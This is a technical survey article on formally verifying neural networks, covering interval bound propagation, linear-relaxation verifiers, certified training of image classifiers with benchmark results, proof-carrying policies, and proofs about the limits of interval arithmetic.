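# Learned systems that satisfy safety constraints by construction: certified training, symbolic pruning and proof-carrying policies

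## What it means to satisfy a constraint by construction

Some machine-learning systems are mathematically guaranteed to obey a stated constraint. For example, a proof may show that no small change to a photograph alters an image classifier's answer, or that a drone's controller returns the drone to a steady hover from any starting state within a certain region. Work on such guarantees draws on machine learning, in which programs acquire their behaviour from data, and on formal verification, which proves programs correct. The two are hard to combine because a learned program consists of a great deal of arithmetic, with no written logic for a proof to follow.

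The learned system is usually a neural network, which consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the result through a simple function. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A policy is a function from what a system observes to what it does, such as a network that turns sensor readings into a steering angle.

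### Testing and proving

Developers normally judge a network by running it on examples held back from training and counting the errors. A more demanding test deliberately searches for inputs that the network gets wrong, but it can miss some that exist. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, using a small network and an image of a handwritten eight. They allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A standard attack, which follows the network's gradients towards a wrong answer, ran for 200 steps with ten random restarts, and the network still classified the worst image the attack found as an eight. An exhaustive search then found an allowed change that made the network answer "two".

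A proof covers every allowed input, so the claim it proves must be exact. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, give the usual form: for every input x, if P(x) holds, then Q(f(x)) holds. Here f is the network, P describes the inputs in question and Q describes the acceptable outputs. P and Q together make up a specification, and a counterexample is an input that satisfies P but whose output breaks Q. For the handwritten eight, P limits the change in each pixel to 0.1, and Q requires "eight" to keep the highest score. The engineers of an aircraft collision-avoidance system wrote a different kind of specification, which requires that the network not output "clear of conflict" if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

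Many properties people want from a network have no such formula. Nobody can write down the set of all images of pedestrians, so, as Cordeiro and colleagues explain, researchers commonly use a small region around each image in a dataset instead. A proof about those regions does not cover a new photograph that falls outside them.

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a specification and tries to prove that the network satisfies the specification or to find a counterexample. It is sound if it never accepts a false claim, and complete if, given enough time, it can prove or refute every claim. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a verifier that always returns "unknown" is sound. It is harder to get useful answers with a practical amount of computation.

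### Interval bounds and what they lose

The useful method that needs the least computation is interval bound propagation (IBP). It replaces the input with a box, meaning a lower and an upper limit for each number in the input, and passes the box through the network layer by layer. Suppose the box has centre c and radius r, where r lists how far each number may stray from the centre. A layer with weights W and bias b sends it to a box with centre Wc + b and radius |W|r, where |W| is W with every minus sign removed. The minus signs are removed because a weight's sign affects the direction of a deviation but not its size. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so IBP only has to apply it to the lower and upper limits. If the final lower limit for the correct class is above the final upper limit for every other class, the classification is proved for the entire box. According to Gowal and colleagues,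 IBP takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network.

The method is sound because the box contains every value the network can produce. The box may also contain many values the network cannot produce. Verification researchers call such a larger, simpler set a relaxation.

A network with one input x between 0 and 1 that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) always outputs 0. IBP starts with centre ½ and radius ½, and both hidden neurons receive the range [0, 1], which ReLU leaves unchanged. The last layer has weights 1 and −1, so the new centre is ½ − ½ = 0, the new radius is ½ + ½ = 1, and IBP returns [−1, 1]. An output of 1 would require the first neuron to output 1 while the second outputs 0, which cannot happen because both receive the same x. Albarghouthi's textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) works through a similar network and attributes the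 error to intervals being non-relational, meaning that they record a range for each value but not how the values vary together. Precision is also lost when the true set of values is slanted or curved, because the smallest upright box around it includes corners that the network never reaches. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) discusses this inaccuracy, which is usually called the wrapping effect.

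Interval bounds can be too loose to prove a property that holds. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a toy steering network whose output must not exceed 20. Its inputs are the distance x to an intruder, between 4 and 6, and the angle of approach y, between 1 and 5. One hidden neuron computes 2x + 3y, the other computes x + y, and the output is their difference. Plain intervals give [11, 27] for the first neuron and [5, 11] for the second, so the output's interval is [0, 22] and the proof fails. If the verifier carries the formulas forward, the difference simplifies to x + 2y, whose true range is [6, 16], and the proof succeeds.

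A verifier can write a ReLU's output as an exact linear formula only when it knows the sign of the ReLU's input. If the input may be negative or positive, the function has a bend and no single straight line describes it. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) includes a tutorial on the CROWN family of verifiers, which enclose the bend between two lines. If the input ranges from l below zero to u above zero, the upper line runs from (l, 0) to (u, u), and the lower line passes through the origin with any slope between 0 and 1. The verifier then works backwards from the output, substituting one layer's lines into the next, until it has a linear bound in terms of the original input. This keeps much of the information about how neurons depend on the same inputs, which interval arithmetic discards. Interval arithmetic is faster, but *The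 Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves that there are limits to what it can establish.

### Why exact answers are expensive

A verifier could reason exactly instead of using relaxations. Each ReLU either passes its input through or outputs zero. Once every ReLU's behavior is fixed, the network reduces to a linear function, and the verifier can use linear programming to check efficiently whether that case contains a violation. But 300 ReLUs allow up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, which is too many to check one by one.

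No known method avoids this growth in general. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) proves that deciding whether some allowed input leads to a specified output is NP-complete. This means that a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but no known method finds solutions quickly in every case. The easy half of the proof uses the method in the paragraph above, guessing the state of each ReLU and then solving one linear program.

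Sälzer and Lange prove NP-hardness by encoding 3SAT in a ReLU network. 3SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations with "or". The expression ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½ equals zero only when x is 0 or 1, so a specification that requires it to be zero forces a continuous input to act as a truth value. A clause is encoded as 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃), which equals 1 exactly when at least one of three such values is 1. With m clauses, the sum of the clause expressions reaches m only if the choice satisfies them all. A fast method for deciding whether the network can output m under this specification would therefore also solve 3SAT quickly. The construction repairs an earlier proof by Katz and colleagues, whose version of the first expression allowed every number between 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange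 also show that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and trained networks may be easier to verify. Sälzer and Lange also show that the problem takes only polynomial time when the number of ReLUs is bounded. A ReLU whose input provably keeps the same sign over the input set is linear there, so a verifier doesn't have to split it into cases. A large network can thus be easy to verify if few of its ReLUs need splitting, and training can reduce that number.

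Practical verifiers use branch and bound. They quickly compute a bound on the whole input set, and if it is inconclusive, they split the set and try again on each part. In the steering example, splitting the angle range at 3 gives output ranges of [2, 16] for the lower half and [6, 20] for the upper half. Neither exceeds 20, so one split is enough to complete the proof that plain intervals could not. Wang and colleagues prove that finitely many splits can bring the bounds arbitrarily close to the true range.

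Cutting the input into smaller pieces tightens the bounds but may never make them exact. For the network that always outputs 0, cutting [0, 1] into 100 equal pieces gives an output interval of [−0.01, 0.01] on each, which proves that the output never exceeds 0.01, but no number of cuts proves that it never exceeds 0. The method therefore suits specifications that hold with some margin far better than those that hold exactly at the limit. It also scales poorly with the number of inputs. Halving every input once produces 32 boxes for a controller with five sensor readings and 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes for a digit image of 28 by 28 pixels. Verifiers can instead split on the state of a ReLU, which restores completeness without cutting up the input.

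The pipeline that Li and colleagues describe runs these tools in order of increasing computation. An attack first searches for a counterexample, then one pass of linear bounds attempts a proof. Branch and bound begins only if both fail, and it processes tens of thousands of pieces in parallel on a graphics processor. It usually has a time limit and returns "unknown" if the limit expires.

### Training with the check in view

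A network trained only for accuracy will often fail the check or exceed the time limit, so researchers bring the specification into training. Counterexample-guided training repeatedly trains the network, searches for an input that violates the specification, and adds that input to the training data, until the search finds no violation. The final search proves that the network meets the specification only if a sound verifier has covered the whole input set. An attack of the kind that missed the altered eight can fail to find violations that exist.

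Li and colleagues report that the loop typically needs a specially designed starting point and that the resulting network may still be hard to verify. Repairing individual points does not train the network to have tight bounds between them. Certified training addresses this by including the verifier's bound in the training objective. The bound is computed with ordinary matrix operations, so training can adjust the weights to improve it just as it adjusts them to reduce errors. Gowal and colleagues found that this training makes even the loose interval bounds fairly tight, though results on image classifiers clearly show that it also lowers accuracy.

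### Proofs that travel with the program

These methods require the user to trust the verifier, which is a large and heavily optimised piece of software. Proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee developed in the 1990s for running programs from untrusted sources, reduces that burden. The producer supplies the program with a proof that it respects the recipient's safety rules. Finding the proof may take a long search, but the recipient only runs a proof checker, a small program that tests each step regardless of how the proof was found. Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, credits Necula with the term and extends the idea to programs that contain neural networks. She argues that even complete verifiers have had bugs and rounding errors that undermine their soundness, and that proving a mature verifier correct would be close to infeasible, whereas a checker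 can be small enough to prove correct.

If a verifier reports a violation, a recipient can confirm it by running the network on the counterexample. A report that no violation exists is much harder to check, because the proof has to account for every branch of the search and may be very long. A proof-carrying policy, which is delivered with a checkable proof of its safety, always needs a proof that no violation exists.

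Even a correct proof relies on a trusted base, which is everything else that must be right for the guarantee to hold. This includes the specification, and Cordeiro and colleagues complain that the standard file format for writing specifications has no formally defined meaning. It also includes the arithmetic. Most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while deployed networks use rounded ones. The same paper cites an algorithm by Jia and Rinard that finds inputs where a network certified over the real numbers fails in rounded arithmetic. If the specification mentions a model of the physical world, that model must be right too. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe a robotic arm for catching space debris whose requirements appeared to hold in simulation, until tests on a physical rig exposed the limits of the hardware. The problems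 with specifications and arithmetic have technical remedies, at least in principle, but a wrong model of the world is harder to deal with because no checker can compare a model with the world.

### Where the guarantee enters

Designers can add a guarantee to a learned system in four ways. They can build it into the training loss, as in certified training, or into the architecture, by ending the network in a layer that cannot output a forbidden value. They can add a filter that blocks or replaces the policy's unsafe actions, which is called a shield when it is computed from a specification. They can also attach a proof to the finished policy. Designers often combine these methods, for example by training on a bound and then attaching the proof that the training made possible.

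"Symbolic pruning" does not name a single settled method. Here it means removing actions, tokens (the fragments of text that a language model produces) or neurons because a logical rule or a proof shows them to be unsafe, invalid or redundant. Removing an unsafe action changes what a system may do, while removing a redundant neuron should make the system smaller without changing its behavior, which the proof is meant to confirm.

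In the strict sense, a system satisfies a constraint "by construction" if it cannot violate the constraint, whatever weights training produces. If a final layer clips a steering command to between −20 and 20 degrees, the network cannot output 25, even with random weights or after retraining. A network trained to be provable has a weaker guarantee. Training makes it likely that a later check will succeed, but the guarantee covers only the inputs for which it does, and any change to the weights requires a new check.

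Constraints cannot always be satisfied by construction in the strict sense. Clipping works because the limit applies to one output at one moment, and a designer can take it directly from the specification. Whether a car avoids hitting the one in front depends on a long sequence of outputs and on how the car responds to each. To enforce this requirement with a layer or a filter, a designer must first work out which commands are still safe in each situation, which requires a model of the car and a separate proof.

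## Image classifiers trained on provable bounds

Researchers have developed certified training mostly on image classifiers. The designer chooses a number ε, and the specification for a labelled image requires the network to give the correct class for every image that differs from it by at most ε in each pixel value. Colour values usually run from 0 to 255, and researchers write ε as a fraction of that range, so an ε of 2/255 lets each value change by up to two steps. They report the trained network's standard accuracy, which is the share of unaltered test images it classifies correctly, and its certified accuracy, which is the share for which a verifier also proves that no allowed change alters the answer.

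### The certified loss

A classifier computes a score, or logit, for each class and predicts the class with the highest logit. For an image of class y, let the margin zᵢ be the logit of y minus the logit of another class i. The specification holds if every margin is positive for every image in the allowed box.

Ordinary training minimises a loss, which measures how badly the network does on the training images. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which for one image equals log(1 + Σ e^(−zᵢ)), where the sum runs over the wrong classes. It is close to zero when all the margins are large and rises as any of them shrinks. Training a network to resist altered images should minimise the highest loss anywhere in the box. Finding that value exactly is as hard as exact verification, so training has to approximate it.

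Adversarial training runs an attack on each training image and uses the loss at the worst altered image the attack finds. This can underestimate the worst-case loss, because the attack may miss a worse image. Certified training uses an upper bound on the worst-case loss instead. As De Palma explains in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), it takes a verifier's lower bound on each margin and substitutes these bounds for the margins in the loss formula. Because the loss can only rise when a margin shrinks, the result, called the certified loss, is never below the true worst case.

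Suppose a classifier scores an image's correct class above two wrong classes by margins of 2 and 3. The ordinary loss is log(1 + e⁻² + e⁻³), or about 0.17. An attack lowers the margins to 0.8 and 1.5, which raises the loss to 0.51. The verifier can guarantee only that the margins never fall below −1 and 0.5, which gives a loss of 1.46. The true worst case lies between 0.51 and 1.46. The gap could exist because the attack is weak, because the bounds are loose, or because no single image brings both margins to their lowest values at once.

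A certified loss below log 2 (about 0.69) proves that the classifier is robust on that image, because the exponentials then sum to less than 1, so every bound must be positive. The adversarial loss of 0.51 is also below log 2, but it does not prove robustness because a stronger attack might raise it.

The verifier gets tighter bounds if it merges the subtraction of logits into the network's last layer. Suppose one neuron h, with a value between 0 and 1, feeds both logits, and the correct class scores 2h and the wrong class h. Bounding the two logits separately gives a lower bound of 0 − 1 = −1 on the margin, which is the correct class's logit minus the wrong one's. Merging the subtraction first simplifies the margin to h, which has a lower bound of 0.

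### Why the loosest bounds trained best

Gowal and colleagues trained networks on the certified loss with interval bounds. In an untrained network the intervals widen at every layer, so the certified loss starts very large. They therefore began with ε near zero and raised it over hundreds of passes through the training images, while gradually shifting the weight from the ordinary loss to the certified one.

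Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) describe two later developments in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues proposed CROWN-IBP, which uses intervals for the hidden layers and CROWN's tighter linear bounds for the output, then gradually shifts to interval bounds alone during training. In 2021, Shi and colleagues shortened the training schedule by using better starting weights, an extra penalty during the early epochs, and layers that rescale the values passing through them.

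CROWN-IBP switches from its tighter bounds to interval bounds partway through training. Training with a tighter relaxation can give lower certified accuracy, which is surprising because a tighter relaxation proves more about any given network. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same network on handwritten digits with five relaxations and ε = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. They ranked the relaxations by how much each could prove about one ordinarily trained network. Interval bounds ranked last, yet training with them gave the highest certified accuracy, 86.8%. Training with hBox, which is provably tighter than intervals, gave 83.7%. CROWN, the tightest on their measure, gave 70.2%, DeepZ gave 69.8%, and CROWN-IBP's bounds, used without the switch to intervals, gave 75.4%.

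Jovanović and colleagues prove that a tighter relaxation cannot by itself lower the best achievable certified accuracy. The weights that give the highest certified accuracy with the looser of two relaxations do at least as well with the tighter one, because it proves every image that the looser one proves. A perfect training procedure would therefore never do worse with the tighter relaxation. Since hBox did do worse than intervals, gradient-based training must have failed to find the good weights.

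Their explanation is that tighter relaxations produce losses that are harder to minimise, because some of these losses are discontinuous and some are very sensitive to changes in the weights.

A jump can occur even in the small network from the previous section that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x). hBox keeps a ReLU's exact formula when its input cannot be negative and otherwise replaces its output with a plain interval. If x runs from 0 to 1, hBox keeps both formulas, which cancel, and it returns exactly 0. If training lowers both neurons' biases by 0.001, their inputs can be slightly negative, so hBox switches to intervals and returns almost [−1, 1]. The gradient just before the switch does not reflect this jump. IBP's bounds are less precise, roughly [−1, 1] in both cases, but they change continuously. CROWN also has a switch, because its lower line has slope 0 if the negative part of the input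 range is at least as long as the positive part, and slope 1 otherwise.

DeepZ has no such switch. It encloses an undecided ReLU between two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l), where l and u are the lower and upper bounds on its input, so discontinuity does not explain its poor result. Sensitivity may explain it instead. The slopes depend on bounds that depend on the weights of earlier layers, so a small change in the weights can alter the loss in a strongly non-linear way. The evidence for this account is experimental. When Jovanović and colleagues modified relaxations to improve one unfavourable property, they often made another worse.

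Smoothing the loss should help if the trouble is its jumps and sharp bends. Averaging a function over random, normally distributed shifts of its inputs turns a jump into a slope. Balauca and colleagues pursued this idea in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2025) and concluded that smoothing makes tight relaxations usable in training. This has weakened the case that they are unusable, but smoothing has not displaced intervals. In 2026, De Palma still calls IBP the method of choice for certified training, and Kaulen and colleagues describe the state of the art as relying on it.

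### Mixing attacks with bounds

Training on interval bounds alone (IBP) makes a network easy to verify but greatly reduces its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the best IBP result that De Palma lists at ε = 2/255 is 68.06% standard and 56.18% certified accuracy. Newer methods use an attack to moderate the certified loss. The resulting networks are too hard to verify with interval bounds, but branch and bound can often verify them after training.

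SABR, which Müller and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies interval bounds to a box smaller than the allowed region. It first runs an attack, then places a box of radius τε around the image the attack found, with τ between 0 and 1. If the box would extend beyond the allowed region, SABR moves its centre inwards. The smaller box gives much tighter intervals and still covers a part of the region where the network does badly. The loss is no longer an upper bound on the worst case, because most of the region lies outside the small box. The guarantee is unaffected because a sound verifier later checks the entire region.

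De Palma and colleagues proposed two simpler combinations in 2024. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the two losses, (1 − α) times the adversarial loss plus α times the certified loss. CC-IBP takes the same weighted average of the margins, then computes the loss. In the example above with α = ½, MTL-IBP gives (0.51 + 1.46)/2, or 0.99. CC-IBP averages 0.8 with −1 and 1.5 with 0.5 to get margins of −0.1 and 1, which give a loss of 0.91. For cross-entropy and other convex losses, the MTL-IBP loss is always at least as high as the CC-IBP loss.

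Both methods become pure adversarial training at α = 0 and pure IBP training at α = 1, and the loss rises continuously in between. As its box grows, SABR's loss rises continuously between the same two extremes. Researchers call such losses "expressive", which here refers to the range of trade-offs a loss can reach, not the functions the network can represent.

The best α depends heavily on ε. For CC-IBP on CIFAR-10, De Palma uses 0.01 at ε = 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. Even a weight of 0.01 can change the loss substantially, because interval bounds on a deep network can be very loose. At the larger ε, the network needs a much larger weight on these bounds to become verifiable, which lowers its accuracy.

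### What a proof costs in accuracy

Adversarially trained networks are more accurate than certified ones and resist attacks better, but verifiers can prove very little about them. De Palma tries to pass some of their accuracy on to certified networks through distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. The teacher has the same seven-layer architecture as the student but was trained only adversarially. The student trains on the CC-IBP loss plus a penalty for differing from the teacher, a combination called CC-Dist.

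The penalty compares the student's features with the teacher's, where features are the values that enter the network's last layer. For each feature, CC-Dist computes an interval that mixes the student's value on the attacked image with its IBP bounds, using the same α as the main loss. It squares the distance from the teacher's value on the unaltered image to the farther end of this interval, then sums the squares over all features. This trains the student to keep its features near the teacher's under attack as well as on clean images. After training, the verifier runs branch and bound for up to 600 seconds on each test image.

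De Palma trained each network six times with and without the teacher. The averages below also include accuracy under AutoAttack, a widely used collection of attacks. TinyImageNet has 200 classes, and ImageNet64 has 1,000 classes, with ImageNet's images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

| Images and ε | Method | Standard (%) | Under AutoAttack (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-Dist | 81.59 | 70.62 | 64.43 |
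| | CC-IBP | 79.83 | 69.03 | 63.51 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-Dist | 55.18 | 36.40 | 35.05 |
| | CC-IBP | 54.13 | 36.06 | 34.89 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 43.86 | 32.30 | 27.61 |
| | CC-IBP | 41.31 | 30.00 | 26.45 |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 28.62 | 18.35 | 14.12 |
| | CC-IBP | 26.41 | 16.75 | 13.56 |

The teacher raises standard accuracy in every setting. It also raises certified accuracy by roughly 0.5 to 1 point, except on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where the difference is well within the variation between runs.

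Of every 100 CIFAR-10 test images, the CC-Dist network for perturbations of up to 2/255 misclassifies about 18 before they are altered. AutoAttack causes it to misclassify another 11. The verifier proves 64 robust, and the remaining 6 or so withstand the attack but have no proof. At 8/255, little more than 1 in 100 images withstand the attack without a proof, so a better verifier could add almost nothing for that network, whose weakness is the large number of unaltered images it misclassifies.

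To measure the trade-off, De Palma compared the first of the six students in each setting with its teacher, and certified both networks on only the first 500 test images because branch and bound takes so long on the teachers.

| Images and ε | Network | Standard (%) | Under AutoAttack (%) | Certified, first 500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Student | 81.55 | 70.71 | 64.4 |
| | Teacher | 88.23 | 73.26 | 1.2 |
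| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Student | 55.13 | 36.80 | 35.8 |
| | Teacher | 78.16 | 41.62 | 0.0 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Student | 43.78 | 32.30 | 32.6 |
| | Teacher | 47.18 | 34.17 | 17.4 |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | Student | 28.17 | 17.87 | 5.6 |
| | Teacher | 40.30 | 25.34 | 0.0 |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the student's standard accuracy is 6.7 points lower than the teacher's, but its certified accuracy is 64.4%, compared with 1.2% for the teacher. At 8/255, the student's standard accuracy is 23 points lower. The teacher resists AutoAttack on more images than the student does, but its certified accuracy is low because its resistance can rarely be proved within the time limit. Certification probably lowers standard accuracy by more than these differences, because the teachers were trained adversarially, which usually lowers standard accuracy too.

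The certified figures in this comparison are rough. The ImageNet64 student reaches 5.6% on the first 500 images but 13.96% on all 50,000, so the first 500 are evidently harder than average. Still, the gap between student and teacher on CIFAR-10 is far too wide for sampling to explain.

Other architectures sometimes achieve higher certified accuracy than ReLU networks. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation radius of 8/255, SortNet, whose architecture limits how fast its outputs can change, reaches 40.39% certified accuracy and 54.84% standard accuracy. No ReLU network in De Palma's comparison exceeds 35.52% certified accuracy.

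### How much of the progress is tuning

A method with an adjustable α can yield many networks, some more accurate and others easier to certify. Published comparisons usually report one network per method, so a new method may look better simply because its inventors chose a different balance or searched longer for good settings. Kaulen and colleagues instead compared Pareto fronts, the sets of networks for which no other setting improves standard or certified accuracy without lowering the other. For each method and benchmark, an automatic search tried 300 combinations of settings, including learning rates, schedules, attack strength and the balance between the losses. It estimated certified accuracy with quick bounds, and alpha-beta-CROWN then verified the best networks with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

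Older methods gained a lot from better tuning. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN-IBP's standard accuracy rose from 71.52% to 76.78% and its certified accuracy from 53.97% to 59.86%. SABR's standard accuracy rose from 79.24% to 81.96% and its certified accuracy from 62.84% to 64.11%, about level with CC-Dist, although SABR has no teacher. Distillation may still help a well-tuned SABR, but better tuning alone produced a larger gain than CC-Dist's teacher.

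At 8/255 the methods barely differ. Plain IBP reached 52.59% standard accuracy and 35.09% certified accuracy after tuning, while MTL-IBP reached 54.18% and 35.27%. Every method that Kaulen and colleagues tested contributes some networks to the combined front, and they conclude that progress at large ε has stalled. De Palma's survey of published results supports this conclusion, with certified accuracy at 8/255 rising only from 34.97% for IBP to 35.52% for CC-Dist. At 2/255, however, the gains are larger than earlier comparisons suggested.

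All these scores have a further weakness, because researchers in this field commonly choose their settings by looking at results on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues do this for comparability, as does De Palma. Test images are supposed to stand in for images the network has not seen, and choosing the settings that work best on them defeats that purpose. Kaulen and colleagues therefore repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning and used the test images only at the end. The new fronts were worse throughout at 2/255 and almost everywhere at 8/255, and they conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overstated performance. The individual proofs remain valid, because they do not depend on how researchers chose the network's settings, but the scores overstate the share of new images for which one should expect a proof.

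Better training has also shifted the difficulty towards verification. In 2026, VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural-network verifiers, added a benchmark that Kaulen proposed, called Challenging Certified Training. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark's six networks, all trained with MTL-IBP. One reaches 83.54% standard and 66.04% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, higher than CC-Dist on both. A wider version reaches 85.37% and 60.28%, but alpha-beta-CROWN hit its 1,000-second limit on another 14.33% of the test images, so the network could be robust on anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61% of them.

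Across all six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 checks timed out. The benchmark samples 60 of the 60,000, ranging from checks that finished within ten seconds to 18 that alpha-beta-CROWN could not settle. Raising the time limit to settle more checks takes a lot of compute. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 seconds to 100, verification time for the MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 fell from 1,311 hours to 208, and the front stayed the same. They would prefer researchers to train networks that can be checked by verifiers that need little compute.

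### Each image needs its own proof

Each proof covers only the box around one image, so a new photograph has no proof until someone runs the verifier on it. A certified accuracy of 64.43% is only an estimate of how often that check would succeed on new photographs.

The proof for a new photograph also establishes less than the proof for a test image, because nobody has labelled the photograph. The verifier can show that the network gives the same answer throughout the box around the photograph, but that answer may be wrong. The proof is still useful if an attacker has already altered the photograph. If the attacker changed no pixel value by more than ε, the original lies inside the box around the altered version, so the network would have given the original the same answer.

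Whether a system can run this check while it operates depends on the verifier. Interval bounds are quick to compute, but they prove less about networks trained with a small α. For the CC-Dist networks at 2/255, De Palma estimates that verifying the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes about 110,000 seconds, or 11 seconds per image on average. The total is nearly seven times the student's training time. A car could not wait 11 seconds to process each camera frame, and its designer would still have to decide what it does when the verifier returns "unknown".

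The verifier's answer may also be wrong. In the main track of VNN-COMP 2026, Ladner and colleagues counted one result from the winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, and 94 from fourth-placed NeuralSAT as incorrect or lacking a counterexample. The organisers eventually want to require verifiers to supply a proof whenever they report that no violation exists.

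## Why provable networks express less: a three-point dataset

Certified classifiers classify fewer unaltered images correctly than ordinary ones. This may be because gradient-based training fails to find networks that are both accurate and provable, or because no such networks exist. Jovanović and colleagues found evidence of problems in training, but that does not rule out the second explanation. Whether such networks exist is a question of expressiveness, the range of functions that a class of networks can represent, and it can be studied without training any networks.

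*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, by Mirman, Baader and Vechev, proves that interval analysis cannot show any ReLU network, whatever its depth or layout, to be fully robust on a certain dataset of three points on a line. The paper also proves that interval analysis fails for networks with one hidden layer on somewhat larger datasets, even when the proof has to cover less of the space around each point.

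### Three points on a line

The inputs −2 and 2 belong to the negative class, and 0 belongs to the positive class. The network outputs one number, and its sign is the predicted class. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so the regions around them meet when their radius reaches 1. Full robustness requires the correct sign at every distance below 1 from each point, so the output must be positive between −1 and 1 and negative from −3 to −1 and from 1 to 3, excluding the endpoints.

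A network with two hidden neurons can compute 1 − |x| as 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). For inputs between −r and r, its output never falls below 1 − r, because one of the two ReLUs is always zero. Interval arithmetic bounds each ReLU separately, so it allows both to reach r at once and gives a lower limit of 1 − 2r. Interval bounds can therefore prove that the output is positive only when r is below ½, although it is positive whenever r is below 1.

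A network with a flat top, such as 1 − 10 ReLU(x − 0.9) − 10 ReLU(−x − 0.9), does better. Between −0.9 and 0.9 both ReLUs are zero, so interval bounds are exact there. Outside that range the output falls steeply, crossing zero at −1 and 1. Interval bounds prove the middle point robust at every radius below 0.95 and the outer points at every radius below 1. Extending the flat top to 0.99 and raising the slopes to 100 raises the middle point's limit to 0.995. According to the theorem, no network can close the gap completely.

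### The proof

Suppose interval bounds proved some network robust at every radius below 1. Its output would be positive just inside −1 and 1 and negative just outside. Because a ReLU network is continuous, its output would be exactly 0 at both points.

The proof then uses the fact that if any ReLU network gives the same output at two different inputs, some box strictly between them has interval bounds that include that output. Here, some box from a to b, with both ends strictly between −1 and 1, must have bounds that include 0. Let r be the larger of |a| and |b|. The box from −r to r contains the box from a to b, and a larger box never gets narrower bounds, so its bounds include 0 too. But r is below 1, so the interval bounds fail to prove a radius that they were assumed to prove.

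The general fact holds because of how a network can map different inputs to the same output. A ReLU maps any two negative numbers to zero, along with every number between them. Addition can map different pairs to the same sum. In the network that computes 1 − |x|, the hidden values are (0, 1) at x = −1 and (1, 0) at x = 1. Both pairs sum to 1, which makes the output 0, and so does the pair halfway between them, (½, ½). No input produces that pair, but the interval box for inputs from −½ to ½ contains it, so the output bounds for that box include 0. Mirman and colleagues extend the argument to whole networks by induction on their operations.

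The argument depends on the activation function never decreasing. A single neuron that computed an absolute value directly would give 1 − |x| with exact interval bounds. In preliminary experiments, though, replacing ReLU with such functions did not make networks easier to train or to prove robust.

### Networks with one hidden layer

In the other impossibility theorem, the regions have gaps between them. The points are 2, 4, 6 and so on, with labels alternating between 1 and −1. The network must output each point's label exactly, and interval bounds must prove that the sign stays correct within a distance α of the point, where α may be well below 1. No network with one hidden layer can do this for ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points, where the brackets mean rounding up. That is 9 points when α is ½ and 25 when it is 0.1.

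The difficulty is again cancellation. Once a ReLU switches on, its output keeps rising, so a network with one hidden layer can turn downwards only by adding another ReLU with an opposing slope. Moving between 1 and −1 over a distance of 2 requires a slope of at least 1 somewhere, and each reversal requires a ReLU of slope 2. Interval arithmetic adds up the sizes of these slopes, which total about 21 after ten reversals, even though the slopes themselves still sum to 1 or −1. With α at 0.1, the bounds reach about 2.1 either side of an output of 1, so they do not prove its sign. Having some ReLUs open to the left shares the error between the two ends of the dataset but does not remove it.

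This theorem depends heavily on the outputs being exactly 1 and −1. With α at 0.1, one hidden layer is enough for any number of points if the output instead triples in size from each point to the next and stays flat across each region. The interval error is then less than a quarter of the output at every point. Changing the sizes of the outputs doesn't get around the three-point theorem, because that theorem concerns only their sign.

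### Any continuous function, approximately

The same three researchers had earlier proved a theorem that seems to suggest the opposite. The classical universal approximation theorem shows that neural networks can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) extends this result to interval bounds. For any continuous function on a closed and bounded set and any error δ, it constructs a ReLU network whose interval bounds on every box are within δ of the function's minimum and maximum on that box.

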